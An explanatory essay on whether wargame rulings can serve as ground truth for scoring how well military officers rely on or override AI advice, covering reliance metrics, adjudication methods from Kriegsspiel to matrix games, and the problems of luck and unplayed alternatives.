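# Can wargame outcomes be used to score how well officers rely on AI advice?

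## Scoring reliance on AI advice, and what a wargame contributes

Military staffs increasingly plan with software that makes recommendations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes AI systems, some in service and most still in development, that identify forces, plan routes, allocate supplies and propose courses of action, which a human officer then accepts or rejects. These systems make mistakes, and an officer can err by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. One way to train people out of both errors is to give them scored feedback that shows, for each case and in total, how their choices compared with a known outcome. This requires cases in which somebody knows whether the advice was right. Wargames, which armies have used to train officers for two centuries, seem a natural source of such cases, but whether they are a sound one depends on how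 their outcomes are decided.

An officer on a brigade staff is planning a river crossing with two possible sites, and an AI system recommends the northern one. She can follow the recommendation or override it. Researchers call that choice reliance and distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. The two often differ. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. A reliance score is therefore based on what the officer did, not on what she says about the system.

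### The two-by-two table

Suppose the officer works through 20 such problems, each with two courses of action, one right and one wrong. The AI system recommends the right one 14 times. Her choices fall into four cells:

| | She follows the advice | She overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice was right (14)** | 12 | 2 (under-reliance) |
| **Advice was wrong (6)** | 4 (over-reliance) | 2 |

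Appropriate reliance means following right advice and overriding wrong advice. In the table, she followed 12 of 14 pieces of right advice, or 86 percent, and overrode 2 of 6 pieces of wrong advice, or 33 percent.

A single total would hide the second figure. The officer chose the right site in 14 cases out of 20. A colleague who followed every recommendation without reading it would also get 14 out of 20, with rates of 100 percent when the advice was right and zero when it was wrong. With a more accurate AI system, this colleague would score higher, and the total would be a weaker guide to what happens when the system fails.

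The simple table has a weakness of its own, which is that it ignores what the officer would have done without advice. If she had already picked the northern site and the system then recommended it, she "followed" the advice only in the sense that she did not change her mind. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for two decisions. The person decides alone, sees the advice, and decides again. With a right or wrong first decision, right or wrong advice and a right or wrong final decision, there are eight possible patterns. Schemmer and colleagues drop the four in which the first decision matched the advice, because nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on the system or on herself. The remaining four give two rates:

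- Relative AI reliance is the number of times the person switched from a wrong first decision to right advice, divided by all cases in which the first decision was wrong and the advice right.
- Relative self-reliance is the number of times the person kept a right first decision against wrong advice, divided by all cases in which the first decision was right and the advice wrong.

The change can alter the diagnosis. Suppose our officer had already chosen the recommended site in 10 of the 14 cases with right advice, and switched to it in 2 of the other 4. Of the 6 cases with wrong advice, she had made the same mistake herself in 3, and she kept her own right answer in 2 of the remaining 3. Her relative AI reliance is 2 out of 4, and her relative self-reliance is 2 out of 3. She looked credulous on the simple table, but she gave up a right answer for the system's wrong one only once, and most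 of her over-reliance consisted of errors she would have made anyway. An instructor would have her practise river crossings before teaching her about the dangers of AI.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Crowd workers had written the fake ones, so the right answers were known. Participants who saw only the advice switched to it in about 30 percent of cases where they were wrong and it was right, and they resisted wrong advice in about 72 percent. When the system also highlighted the words that led to its advice, the first rate rose to about 39 percent and the second hardly changed. A single accuracy figure would not have shown that the gain came only from participants accepting correct advice more often.

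### Which measures need the right answer

Researchers now use many other measures, which *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) lists with their limitations. The table below applies six of them to the officer's 20 decisions.

| Measure | Calculation | Officer's result | Needs the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice, out of all decisions | 16 of 20 | No |
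| Switch fraction | Switches to the advice, out of all first decisions that differed from it | 3 of 7 | No |
| Weight of advice | Distance moved towards the advice, as a share of the full distance | Only for numerical answers | No |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Right final decisions, out of all first decisions that differed from the advice | 4 of 7 | Yes |
| Relative AI reliance | As above | 2 of 4 | Yes |
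| Relative self-reliance | As above | 2 of 3 | Yes |

The three measures that work without a right answer are easier to collect in a military exercise. The agreement fraction needs only a log of recommendations and orders. The switch fraction and the weight of advice also need a record of what the officer had decided before she saw the advice. All three measure how far an officer follows the system's advice, but not whether doing so was wise, because a switch to bad advice counts the same as a switch to good advice. Campagner and colleagues found that this difference matters in practice. In four medical studies with 330 practitioners and more than 15,000 decisions, people and AI systems agreed in up to 81 percent of cases, while the effect of the advice on decision quality varied widely.

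They also object to the two Schemmer rates on statistical grounds. Both rates use only part of the data, so they come with wider margins of error. The officer's 20 decisions left 4 cases for one rate and 3 for the other, which is far too few to grade anybody. (Their further complaint, that the combined Schemmer measure can only be 0 or 1, seems mistaken. Schemmer and colleagues define it as the pair of rates and treat a perfect score on both as a theoretical goal.)

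Researchers have not settled on one approach. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, of which ten used the simple table, ten used the Schemmer approach and two used a scheme that keeps all eight patterns. In 20 of the 22, the participants were novices at the task, so most of the evidence on these scores does not come from professionals doing their own work.

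### Forecasters and planners

All the measures of appropriate reliance require somebody to know whether the advice was right. Otherwise, nobody can tell which of the table's two rows a decision belongs in, and only the totals for "followed" and "overrode" remain.

In some professions, it is easy to find out how good a judgment was. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain for Tuesday knows by Wednesday whether it rained. The rain gauge records the result whatever the forecast was, and the forecast doesn't affect the weather. If a computer model had advised 40 percent, the same reading can be used to judge the model too. The forecaster collects hundreds of these results a year.

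A military planner has almost none of this. Most plans are never carried out. A commander who does carry one out does so only once, against an enemy who reacts to it, and luck strongly affects the result. Above all, nobody carries out the plan the staff rejected. If the officer overrides the AI system, crosses at the southern site and loses a third of her force, she still does not know what would have happened in the north. Real planning also offers more than two options, so she may have been right to reject the advice but chosen a poor alternative.

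Recent military tests have avoided the problem by having someone judge the plans on paper. In a US Air Force experiment called DASH 3, AI tools and human operators both produced courses of action for simulated battle problems. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97 percent of the best tool's proposals were viable and tactically valid, against 48 percent of the human ones. She does not say who judged them. The officer in charge told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the scenario deliberately took the operators outside their normal training, and that the winning tool's developers had cleaned up the data beforehand. Even taken at face value, the percentages show only how many plans were judged able to work, not whether any of them would have beaten the alternative.

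### What a wargame is, and who decides

A wargame gives the planner a substitute for the missing result. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) uses the wargaming analyst Peter Perla's definition of a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare that involves no actual forces, and in which players on opposing sides influence events and respond to them. The players make real decisions, but the results are invented, so someone has to decide what each move achieves. This is called adjudication. Each such decision is a ruling, and the person, panel or AI system that makes it is the umpire. If the officer sends her brigade across at the northern site, the umpire rules on whether it gets across and with what losses.

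Wargamers have long disputed how much freedom the umpire should have. In 1824 a Prussian lieutenant, Georg von Reisswitz, published the rules of a game that became known as Kriegsspiel, German for "wargame". Two sides wrote orders for troops on a detailed map. An umpire moved the pieces, told each side only what it could plausibly see, and worked out casualties from dice and printed tables. The Prussian army adopted the game to train officers. The tables gave every player the same treatment, but they were slow to use, and officers complained that the arithmetic crowded out the tactics. In the 1870s Jakob Meckel criticised the rules as cumbersome, and in 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping the tables and dice and letting an experienced officer decide what would happen. His version, free Kriegsspiel, ran much faster, but it made the result depend on who was umpiring.

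Wargamers still distinguish between rigid adjudication, in which fixed rules produce the ruling, and free adjudication, in which the umpire decides by judgement alone. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result that the umpire may overrule. Anyone who wants to grade trainees faces the same problem the Prussians did, because a printed table can be consistently wrong and an experienced umpire's accuracy can vary from day to day.

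### Four formats

Modern exercises come in many forms, and four of them differ in ways that matter for scoring.

A seminar game is a discussion in which players present their plans, and experts on the umpire's staff judge what the plans would achieve and describe the new situation. Turnitsa notes that the format has few formal rules and that the staff can return to an earlier point in the game to try an alternative.

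In a matrix game, a player states an action, its intended effect and reasons it would succeed, and other players give reasons it would fail. An umpire, a vote or a dice roll then decides the outcome.

In a computer-adjudicated game, a combat model calculates the results of the players' moves. These models give far more detailed results than a discussion can, but Turnitsa points out that they need specialist operators and a lot of data preparation. Tabletop games with a map, counters and a rulebook are similar but simpler, and people apply the rules by hand.

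A fixed-answer scenario is an exercise problem whose correct answer the author sets before anyone plays. The players' decisions can be compared with the answer key, so they do not need a ruling. The hotel reviews in the Schemmer experiment worked this way, although the experiment was not a wargame.

### The search for a precedent

Searches of preprints and the open web found no exercise, military or civil, that scored people's reliance on AI advice against a wargame's rulings, though armed forces may have run one without publishing it. For now, any case for or against such scores has to rest on related work in wargaming, combat modelling, educational assessment and reliance experiments.

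AI has mostly been used in wargames in roles other than adviser. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI system played the opponent of NATO defence attachés in an imaginary Arctic crisis, and the organisers state that they were neither training the attachés nor evaluating their decisions. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an AI agent that umpired a wargame for a group of officers. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes an older US Army trial in which one team of eight officers planned by hand and another team of eight used planning software. The two teams' plans were of comparable quality, but this comparison does not show whether the second team accepted the software's good suggestions and rejected its bad ones.

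The best military data on reliance come from a test that was not a wargame. Kahn and colleagues showed 236 West Point cadets pictures of aircraft and asked whether each was friendly or hostile, which depended on three visible features. The cadets gave an answer, received advice in most rounds from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers counted errors of reliance on the AI only in the easier rounds, because a hidden feature in the harder ones could make the advice impossible for a cadet to check. Cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9 percent of the 516 remaining trials, compared with 9 percent for members of the public of similar age and education. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers estimate with a statistical model that the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent,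 about twice as high.

Civilian games come closer. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) gave AI advice to players of *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and conquest in which the rules resolve every conflict without dice. Novices accepted 32.6 percent of the suggested moves and veterans 6.4 percent. The researchers related the kind of advice a player received to the points gained in each turn, but they did not mark individual suggestions as right or wrong, so the results don't show whether the veterans were right to reject so many. An emergency-response simulation in *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025) has most of what is needed to score reliance. Its measures include the number of times human experts overrode the AI system's task assignments and, separately, the percentage of deployments that sent the wrong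 team or sent it to the wrong place. Matching each override to the deployment it changed would be a first step towards the two-by-two table.

The nearest precedent is a naval game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026). The study analysed 26 players, none of them recruited as officers. Each commanded a carrier group with five aircraft. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the carrier, and another recommended how many to send to attack. The computer scored the damage to both carriers and logged every recommendation and order. Both advisers were imperfect. The defensive one, for example, tended to recommend launching several aircraft at once as soon as the enemy appeared, but scores were higher among players who launched late and gradually.

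The players received some advice worth overriding and a computed final score, but no score for individual decisions, and they drew the wrong lesson from the total. After a bad game, they often kept the defensive approach that had contributed most to the loss and instead delayed their attacks, which mattered less. Parakh and Feigh had too few players to make fine distinctions, and they inferred the best strategy from the players' scores. Still, the result suggests that a final score may not teach officers when to override an AI system.

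## What an outcome must satisfy to count as a ground truth

The players in the naval game had only a final score to learn from. To give an officer feedback on a single choice, an instructor needs an outcome for that choice and must be able to defend that outcome if the officer objects.

Take another decision at the same river. The brigade can cross at dawn or wait until after dark. The AI system recommends dawn, the officer follows the recommendation, and the umpire rules that the crossing fails. On the two-by-two table this looks like over-reliance, because she followed advice that turned out badly. But that entry treats the umpire's ruling as the ground truth, meaning the outcome or answer against which an instructor marks a choice right or wrong. A ruling can serve that purpose only if it passes five tests:

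- Clarity: anyone who reads the record can tell whether the outcome occurred.
- Repeatability: the same move gets the same ruling when somebody judges it again.
- Independence: neither the trainee nor the AI adviser influenced the ruling.
- Validity: the ruling matches what would happen in the real situation the game represents.
- Attribution: the outcome shows that the advice was better or worse than the alternative the trainee had.

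### Clarity and the clairvoyant

"The crossing failed" could mean that nobody reached the far bank, or that the brigade got across but took losses the division could not accept. An officer who had two battalions over the river by noon might reasonably call the same crossing a success.

Decision analysts have a standard check for this problem, the clairvoyance test. They ask whether a clairvoyant who knows every fact, past and future, but exercises no judgement could answer the question as worded. In *Decision Flexibility* (2013), the clairvoyant can tell a gambler how the next coin flip will land, but not whether he should consider betting on horses instead. She would need to know what counts as failure before she could answer "Will the crossing fail?", but she could answer "Will at least two battalions be on the far bank by 09:00, with fewer than 30 vehicles lost?" She could not answer "Should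 the officer have followed the AI system?", because that question asks for a judgement.

Forecasting tournaments, where organisers score people on the probabilities they give to future events, apply the same test to their questions. A question passes if the organisers can settle it within a set time and with little room for debate (Tetlock 2015, *Edge Master Class 2015*). Vaguer questions let forecasters who were wrong make excuses. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues 2014) describes two common ones, that the event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. An officer whose crossing fails can use either excuse unless the umpire set the deadline and the acceptable losses beforehand.

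Even specialists find it hard to write questions with clear outcomes. FutureSearch, which uses AI to write forecasting questions, reports that the forecasting platform Metaculus annuls roughly 8 percent of its questions because of ambiguity or other problems. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a betting market on whether US forces would enter Iran. Traders agreed that an F-15E rescue operation did not count, and the price fell almost to zero. The system that settled the bets then ruled that it did count. A statistical method for identifying skilled traders would class those who bet "no" as unskilled losers, although they were responding to public information about an unclear criterion. Scoring officers' reliance on AI against unclear rulings would produce the same kind of error.

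Tetlock describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because questions worded precisely enough for anyone to settle cleanly tend to concern small things. It is easy to establish whether two battalions were across by 09:00, but the division commander wants to know whether the crossing helped to win the battle. One of Tetlock's workarounds is to ask forecasters whether a panel of experts will say, at the end of the year, that Russia has become more aggressive. The panel's answer settles the question, so nobody has to define "more aggressive".

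An umpire's ruling is the same kind of fact. "The umpire ruled that the crossing failed" passes the clairvoyance test, since the clairvoyant only has to look in the umpire's log. But the statement would be just as clear if the umpire had tossed a coin. It is about the umpire's decision and gives no information about whether a real brigade would have got across.

### Repeatability

Suppose the instructor gives the umpire the same map, orders and enemy positions a week later, and this time the umpire rules that the crossing succeeds. The officer's mark changes from wrong to right, although she has done nothing different.

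In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how often outcomes change when AI umpires judge the same action a second time. The test used 378 player actions from nine games. For each action, the umpire set a target number and a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed, so only a change in the umpire's judgement could change the result. The second judging changed 3 to 6 percent of outcomes when the umpire started from a rulebook number it could adjust, and 14 to 16 percent when it set the number on its own.

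Totals can hide this kind of instability. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful actions changed by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out. Trainees receive scored feedback on each case, so every one of the 40 reversals would affect someone's feedback.

Repeatability is also the easiest of the five tests to pass for the wrong reasons. A rulebook passes it even when its numbers are wrong because, as Epstein points out, a stable result isn't necessarily a correct one.

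### Independence

Umpires are easier to influence than a rain gauge. The officer may argue her case unusually well, or the umpire may know her reputation.

The AI adviser's influence is harder to see. An umpire who reads the recommendation before making the ruling may lean towards it. If the umpire is an AI system built on the same model as the adviser, the two may share a mistaken belief about, for example, how long engineers need to build a floating bridge. That mistake would lead the adviser to recommend crossing at dawn and the umpire to rule that the crossing succeeds. Epstein also cites research in which AI judges favoured their own text, and did so more strongly the better they were at recognising it.

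If an umpire always ruled in the AI's favour, the rulings would be perfectly clear and repeatable. But officers who followed every recommendation would get full marks, and those who caught the AI's errors would lose marks for it.

A similar problem arises in wargames with powerful sponsors. Stephen Downes-Martin, whom Epstein quotes, argues that the umpire is "the dominant player" rather than a neutral controller, because whoever decides the results of moves controls the reality everyone else sees. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017) advises organisers not to let the sponsor or key stakeholders umpire the game or play Blue, usually the sponsor's own side, and to have an independent board review the adjudication. By the same reasoning, the office that bought the AI system should not umpire a game that scores officers for overriding it.

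### Validity

A clear, repeatable and independent ruling can still be wrong. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, uses the term "game artifacts" for defects in a simulation that corrupt its cause-and-effect relationships. His examples include an umpire who looks up the result of an engagement in the wrong weapons table and a computer display that shows an enemy unit far from its proper position. He rejects the habit of attributing such errors to the fog of war. It is fair to test an officer's judgement when she does not know where the enemy's guns are because her scouts could not see them, but if the guns destroy her brigade because the weapons table gives them twice their real range, the instructor is marking her on a result caused by the table's error.

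An umpire can correct a table, but it is much harder to deal with the parts of war that nobody understands well enough to put in one. Rubel argues that these gaps make knowledge from wargames conditional and at best "indicative", meaning it can point to possibilities and potential causes and effects but cannot truly predict.

Validity is therefore a matter of degree, and it can vary within a single game. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive. That lesson was not conditional on the game's assumptions, because the game used the real rule. An umpire at the river would have similarly strong grounds for ruling that the officer had failed to request the bridging engineers, but much weaker grounds for ruling that the defenders held their nerve.

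### Attribution: the branch nobody played

Now suppose that the ruling on the dawn crossing passes all of these tests. The umpire defined failure in advance, would rule the same way again and had no stake in the result, and a real brigade crossing that morning would have failed too. The AI system's advice may still have been right. The argument goes as follows:

1. Advice is wrong only if the officer had a better option.
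2. To find out whether she had one, somebody has to know how both options would have turned out.
3. The players played out only the dawn crossing.
4. The ruling therefore gives no information about the crossing after dark, which might have gone even worse.
5. Where luck plays a part, the ruling also gives only one of the results that the dawn crossing could have had.
6. So the failure does not establish that the advice was wrong, and a success would not have established that it was right.

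An instructor could reject the first premise and count advice as right if the plan succeeds and wrong if it fails. That rule is simple, but when the brigade's position is so bad that neither crossing can work, all advice counts as wrong, and an officer earns credit for overriding it in favour of another plan that fails.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) identifies a similar flaw in ordinary reliance scores. In its hypothetical example, two people sort images into 1,000 categories. On their own, Avery is right 80 percent of the time and Blake 50 percent. Their AI adviser is right only 10 percent of the time, but Avery and Blake can always tell when it is. Both accept its answer when it is right and otherwise answer for themselves, so both get nearly perfect reliance scores, even though Avery gets 82 percent of the answers right and Blake 55 percent. Blake gets full credit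 for rejecting bad advice even when his own answer is also wrong.

Planning differs from the tasks in most reliance experiments at the fourth step. In the hotel-review study, a review was fake or genuine whatever the participant said about it, and that one fact determined whether each possible answer was right. The same was true of the friendly and hostile aircraft at West Point. But a river crossing has no result until somebody attempts it, and the failure of one plan does not imply that the other would have succeeded.

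There are ways around the third premise. The umpire can take the game back to the decision and play the other branch, or a computer can replay both. But in a replay with human players, everyone knows more about the enemy than they did the first time, and the second ruling has to pass the same tests as the first. Another way is to give many groups the same problem before the training begins, assign half of them at random to cross at dawn and half after dark, and compare the results, but this takes a lot of staff time for one test question. Rubel notes that most wargames are run only once.

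### Good advice and bad dice

To illustrate the fifth premise, suppose the umpire decides each crossing with a 20-sided die. The dawn crossing succeeds on a roll of 7 or more (a 70 percent chance), and the crossing after dark succeeds on a roll of 13 or more (a 40 percent chance). The AI system is right to recommend dawn. Yet 30 percent of the officers who follow its advice will fail, and 40 percent of those who override it and cross after dark will succeed. An instructor who marks by results would wrongly fault the first group for relying too much on the system and praise the second group for overriding it.

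Playing each branch once does not solve the problem. If the umpire rolls separately for the two crossings, the dawn crossing succeeds and the dark one fails in 42 percent of cases, which correctly favors dawn. In 12 percent of cases, the reverse happens and the worse option looks better. In the remaining 46 percent, both crossings succeed or both fail, so the instructor cannot tell which choice was better.

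Rubel treats chance as a basic feature of war. Commanders cannot control the thousands of small accidents that affect a battle, so "right" decisions do not guarantee success. If they did, wargames would be unnecessary. Forecasters face the same problem with questions decided by a few minutes or inches, which Tetlock calls "close calls". He considers them a serious source of noise, though not serious enough to hide the patterns in the data. But his tournament had more than 200 questions, while an officer might make only a dozen decisions worth scoring in an exercise. Instructors also have to guard against outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it ends badly.

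### Grading the strategy

One response is to grade officers on whether following the advice was sensible at the time, rather than on how things turned out. Fok and Weld call the first standard strategy-graded reliance and the second outcome-graded reliance. The two-by-two table uses the outcome-graded standard, which *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes as the usual one. Under the strategy-graded standard, a person relies appropriately if they accept advice when the AI system is expected to do better than they would alone, and reject it otherwise.

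Fok and Weld have two objections to outcome grading. First, nobody can know whether reliance was appropriate until the result is known. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the patient then had an unlucky outcome. Second, identical decisions can receive opposite marks. For example, an AI system predicts that neither of two borrowers with identical loan applications will default, but one does. A loan officer who accepted both predictions was right once and wrong once, although she could not have told the two cases apart. In their most extreme example, a person who is right 60 percent of the time accepts advice from a system that is right 99.999 percent of the time, and the advice turns out to be wrong. Under outcome grading, this counts as over-reliance, which seems absurd.

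Strategy grading would protect the officer at the river from a bad roll, but graders would have to decide which information she should have used. Fok and Weld list several possibilities. If she knows only that the system has a better record than she does, she should always follow it, and together they will never do better than the system alone. If she can also see the details of the case, she can do better. Their example is an experienced photographer who overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow, where it is known to be unreliable. Similarly, an officer might know that the system tends to underestimate rivers after heavy rain.

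Strategy grading makes the score less sensitive to any one result, but it still needs a ground truth. Evaluators can say that the AI system is expected to outperform the officer only if they have a reliable record of earlier cases in which the right answer was known.

### The decision-theoretic version

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the same idea into a formal measure. Like Schemmer and colleagues, they consider only cases in which the officer's own recommendation, *y*ᴴ, differs from the AI system's recommendation, *y*ᴬᴵ. Her reliance level is the probability that her final action, *a*, is the one the system recommended:

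γ = Pr(*a* = *y*ᴬᴵ | *y*ᴬᴵ ≠ *y*ᴴ)

They compare the officer with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same information, *v*: the details of the case and both recommendations. The decision-maker knows how often each recommendation is right in cases that look like this one, but not how this case will turn out, and picks the recommendation with the higher expected payoff given *v*. The appropriate reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the decision-maker would pick the AI system's recommendation. Following the system more often than that is over-reliance, and following it less often is under-reliance.

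The rate alone is not enough, because an officer can follow the system exactly as often as she should but on the wrong occasions. Suppose she and the system disagree on 20 crossings, 10 in dry weather and 10 after rain, and one of the two is right each time. The system has an 80 percent chance of being right in dry weather but only a 30 percent chance after rain. The rational decision-maker follows it in dry weather and overrides it after rain, so the appropriate reliance level is 50 percent. The officer follows it in 8 of the dry cases and 6 of the wet ones, a level of 70 percent. With one point for each right choice, the expected scores are as follows.

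| Quantity | How it is calculated | Expected score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | The better of two fixed rules, always following the system or never following it | 11.0 |
| Rational benchmark | The best choice in each case, given the information available | 15.0 |
| Benchmark at her reliance level | The best score for someone who follows the system in 14 cases, as she did | 13.4 |
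| Her performance | Her actual choices | 11.4 |

Good judgement about when to follow the system could have added 4 points to the baseline, but the officer gained only 0.4. Guo and colleagues divide the rest into two losses. Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and here it is 1.6 points (15.0 minus 13.4), or 40 percent of the possible gain. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases, and here it is 2.0 points (13.4 minus 11.4), or 50 percent. Telling this officer to be more sceptical of AI would address the smaller loss, but she mainly needs to learn how rain affects the system's advice.

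The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered questions from the US law school admission test with an AI system's help. Bansal and others suspected that explanations had made participants over-rely on the system. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did follow the system too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the drop in performance came from not recognising which questions the system had got wrong.

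For wargames, the framework handles luck better than the unplayed branch. It scores choices by their expected payoff, so one bad roll does not make good advice wrong. But estimating that payoff takes a lot of data. Guo and colleagues illustrate the method with 200 people who make 20 decisions each. If every case is different, as planning problems usually are, the method can only set limits on the benchmark. The upper limit assumes that the rational decision-maker could foresee how each recorded case would turn out, so it still depends on hindsight.

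The framework also assumes that one true answer, *y*, can score both recommendations, whichever one the person chose. Test questions have such an answer, but at the river a trainer would need to know the chances of success for both the dawn crossing and the crossing after dark. An umpire could estimate both and write them down before rolling the die. The officer's mark would then depend entirely on how good those estimates were, rather than on her luck or which branch she played.

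## Seminar and matrix games: outcomes that rest on an umpire's judgement

In seminar and matrix games, umpires estimate the chances of each crossing using their own judgement or that of experts and players, so the officer's mark would depend on how good that judgement is. The two formats differ in who can influence the ruling and in how much of the reasoning is written down.

### The crossing in a seminar game

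The officer tells the facilitator, who runs the discussion, that her brigade will cross at the northern site at dawn. An engineer says the floating bridge will take four hours to build. An artillery specialist expects enemy guns to hit it within two, and an intelligence analyst doubts that the guns are in range. If nobody agreed on rules beforehand, the facilitator alone may have to turn these opinions into a result, according to OPAnalytics' *Adjudication*, background reading for a military wargaming course in Australia. He might announce that one battalion is across and the bridge is destroyed, then ask the officer what she does next.

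In open adjudication, the umpires discuss the result with the players in the room, so the officer can defend her plan. In closed adjudication, they decide without her. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication at the US Naval War College, explains how the closed version works in large games there in *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022). Players send in orders through a system that resembles email with maps. The umpires sort the orders by time and area, work out where the two sides meet, argue about the likely results and send each team a situation report containing only what its commander would know.

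In one game, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move, and the umpires answered with 214 pieces of feedback. Sorting the orders can take a third of the time available, and a day with two moves leaves about two hours for adjudication. The umpires therefore aim for a coherent story rather than a verdict on each order. If the crossing fails in a story that also includes a missed air strike and a late fuel convoy, the officer may never find out whether her choice, the air strike or the convoy was responsible. An instructor would then have trouble marking the option she chose, and even more trouble marking the one she rejected.

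### The crossing in a matrix game

A matrix game deals with one action at a time. The officer's turn might go like this:

1. She states the action and its intended effect: the brigade crosses at the northern site at dawn, so that two battalions are on the far bank by 09:00.
2. She gives her reasons. There will be fog until 08:00, and the engineers have rehearsed at this site.
3. Her opponents give reasons why it will fail. The river is high after rain, and the brigade has only one set of bridging equipment.
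4. The umpire weighs the arguments and sets the odds of success at 70 percent.
5. Somebody rolls a 20-sided die, and the crossing succeeds on a 7 or more.

OPAnalytics describes two ways to keep the argument short. The player can list the points in favour and the others summarise the points against, or everyone can give only their three best reasons.

Matrix games are better for scoring than seminar games mainly because the umpire's odds are separate from the die roll. When a crossing fails in a seminar game, the umpire may have thought the plan was bad, or good but unlucky. In a matrix game, the instructor can see that the umpire gave the plan a 70 percent chance and that it failed because the officer rolled a 4.

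The disadvantage is that the odds depend on the arguments, and the trainee makes half of them. Jones, in *Expressing Uncertainty*, observes that the odds in a matrix game depend partly on how well players express or hide their own uncertainty and detect other people's. AI advice would make this worse. If the system explains its recommendation, an officer who follows it can read out the system's reasons, while an officer who overrides it must think of her own. The first officer may get better odds because her case was better prepared, even if her plan was no better. This would break the independence test without anybody intending it.

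### Odds from everyone at the table

Major Tom Mouat, who commands the British armed forces' wargaming school, has a method he calls estimative probability, in which the participants, rather than a single umpire, set the odds. Epstein, who adapted the method for his experiment with AI umpires, describes it as follows. After the arguments, each participant privately chooses a card with odds between 10 and 90 percent, and everyone reveals their cards at the same time. In a group of fewer than about twenty, the median (the middle value) becomes the odds, and the organisers record how much the chosen odds varied.

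Suppose seven participants judge the dawn crossing and their cards read 10, 50, 60, 70, 70, 80 and 80 percent. The median is 70, but the average is 60 because one sceptic pulls it down. Using the median limits the influence of any one extreme estimate. Revealing the cards at the same time stops a captain from waiting to see what the colonel thinks.

Asking for numbers also avoids misunderstandings. In the Professional Wargaming slides *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, Mouat notes that English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30 percent chance. If a player calls something "impossible", Mouat asks for a percentage.

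The decision-theoretic version of a reliance score needs an estimate made before the die is rolled, and the cards come close to providing it. Participants normally give odds only for the action the player chose, so they would need to hold up a second card for the crossing after dark. The officer would also have to sit out the vote on her own plan. Even then, the median would be an opinion, and all seven participants could share the same mistake.

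### What a scorer finds in the record

The table shows what each procedure typically leaves behind.

| Procedure | On record | Missing for a reliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar game, closed ruling | Orders and situation reports | The odds, the result of each separate order and often the umpires' reasons |
| Seminar game, open ruling | The announced result and any notes of the discussion | The odds, and a ruling the trainee did not influence |
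| Matrix game, umpire sets the odds | The action, reasons on both sides, the odds, the die roll and the result | The odds of the alternative, and why the umpire chose that number |
| Matrix game, estimative method | The same, plus each participant's odds | The odds of the alternative |

In all four cases, organisers would also have to log the AI system's recommendation and the officer's first decision. OPAnalytics warns that a simple replay of a game is rarely enough for analysis, because it omits the players' reasoning and the records that analysts need to trace a strange result to its source.

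When a ruling looks wrong, the umpire can sometimes rewind the game and continue with a different result. OPAnalytics lists several obstacles besides the players' knowledge of what happened the first time. The schedule is usually full, and analysts can mix up the data from the two versions. A player who got into trouble by attacking too boldly the first time may also be cautious the second time.

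### The umpire as a player

In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argues that the umpire is the dominant player. He thinks wargames about unfamiliar problems produce unreliable results for two main reasons: people believe umpires are impartial, and designers treat the players' decisions as the game's main product. In an earlier conference version, Downes-Martin (2011) contrasts two kinds of problem.

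The first is ordinary tactical combat. The umpire knows from physics and long experience of small-unit actions what could happen, such as how far the guns reach and what losses a force usually takes. He only has to pick one of the possible results, by rolling dice or choosing.

The second is something like an information war during a regional nuclear conflict. Nobody has ever fought one, so there are no statistics to consult. The umpire has to decide what could happen, what did happen, and what each side learns about it. He understands the subject no better than the players do, and in effect he makes up the rules as the game goes along.

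Downes-Martin doubts that expert advisers solve this problem. People with long and successful careers tend to be overconfident in situations they have not met before, and if the advisers understand the problem better than the players, it is unclear why they are not playing. He also compares the conditions in wargaming with those behind scientific fraud. Nearly all known cases of fraud involved people who thought they knew the answer, were under career pressure and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. All three conditions are likely in an important wargame with senior participants. He proposes treating umpires as players and recording and analysing their behaviour in the same way.

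Downes-Martin limits his argument to novel problems, which he contrasts with games that educate officers about well-understood situations. A river crossing is mostly well understood, since engineers know how long a bridge takes to build and gunners know the range of their guns. His criticism would therefore apply less to reliance scores based on such problems than to scores based on a cyber campaign or a nuclear crisis. But instructors may also want to know how officers handle AI advice in unfamiliar situations, where his argument applies in full.

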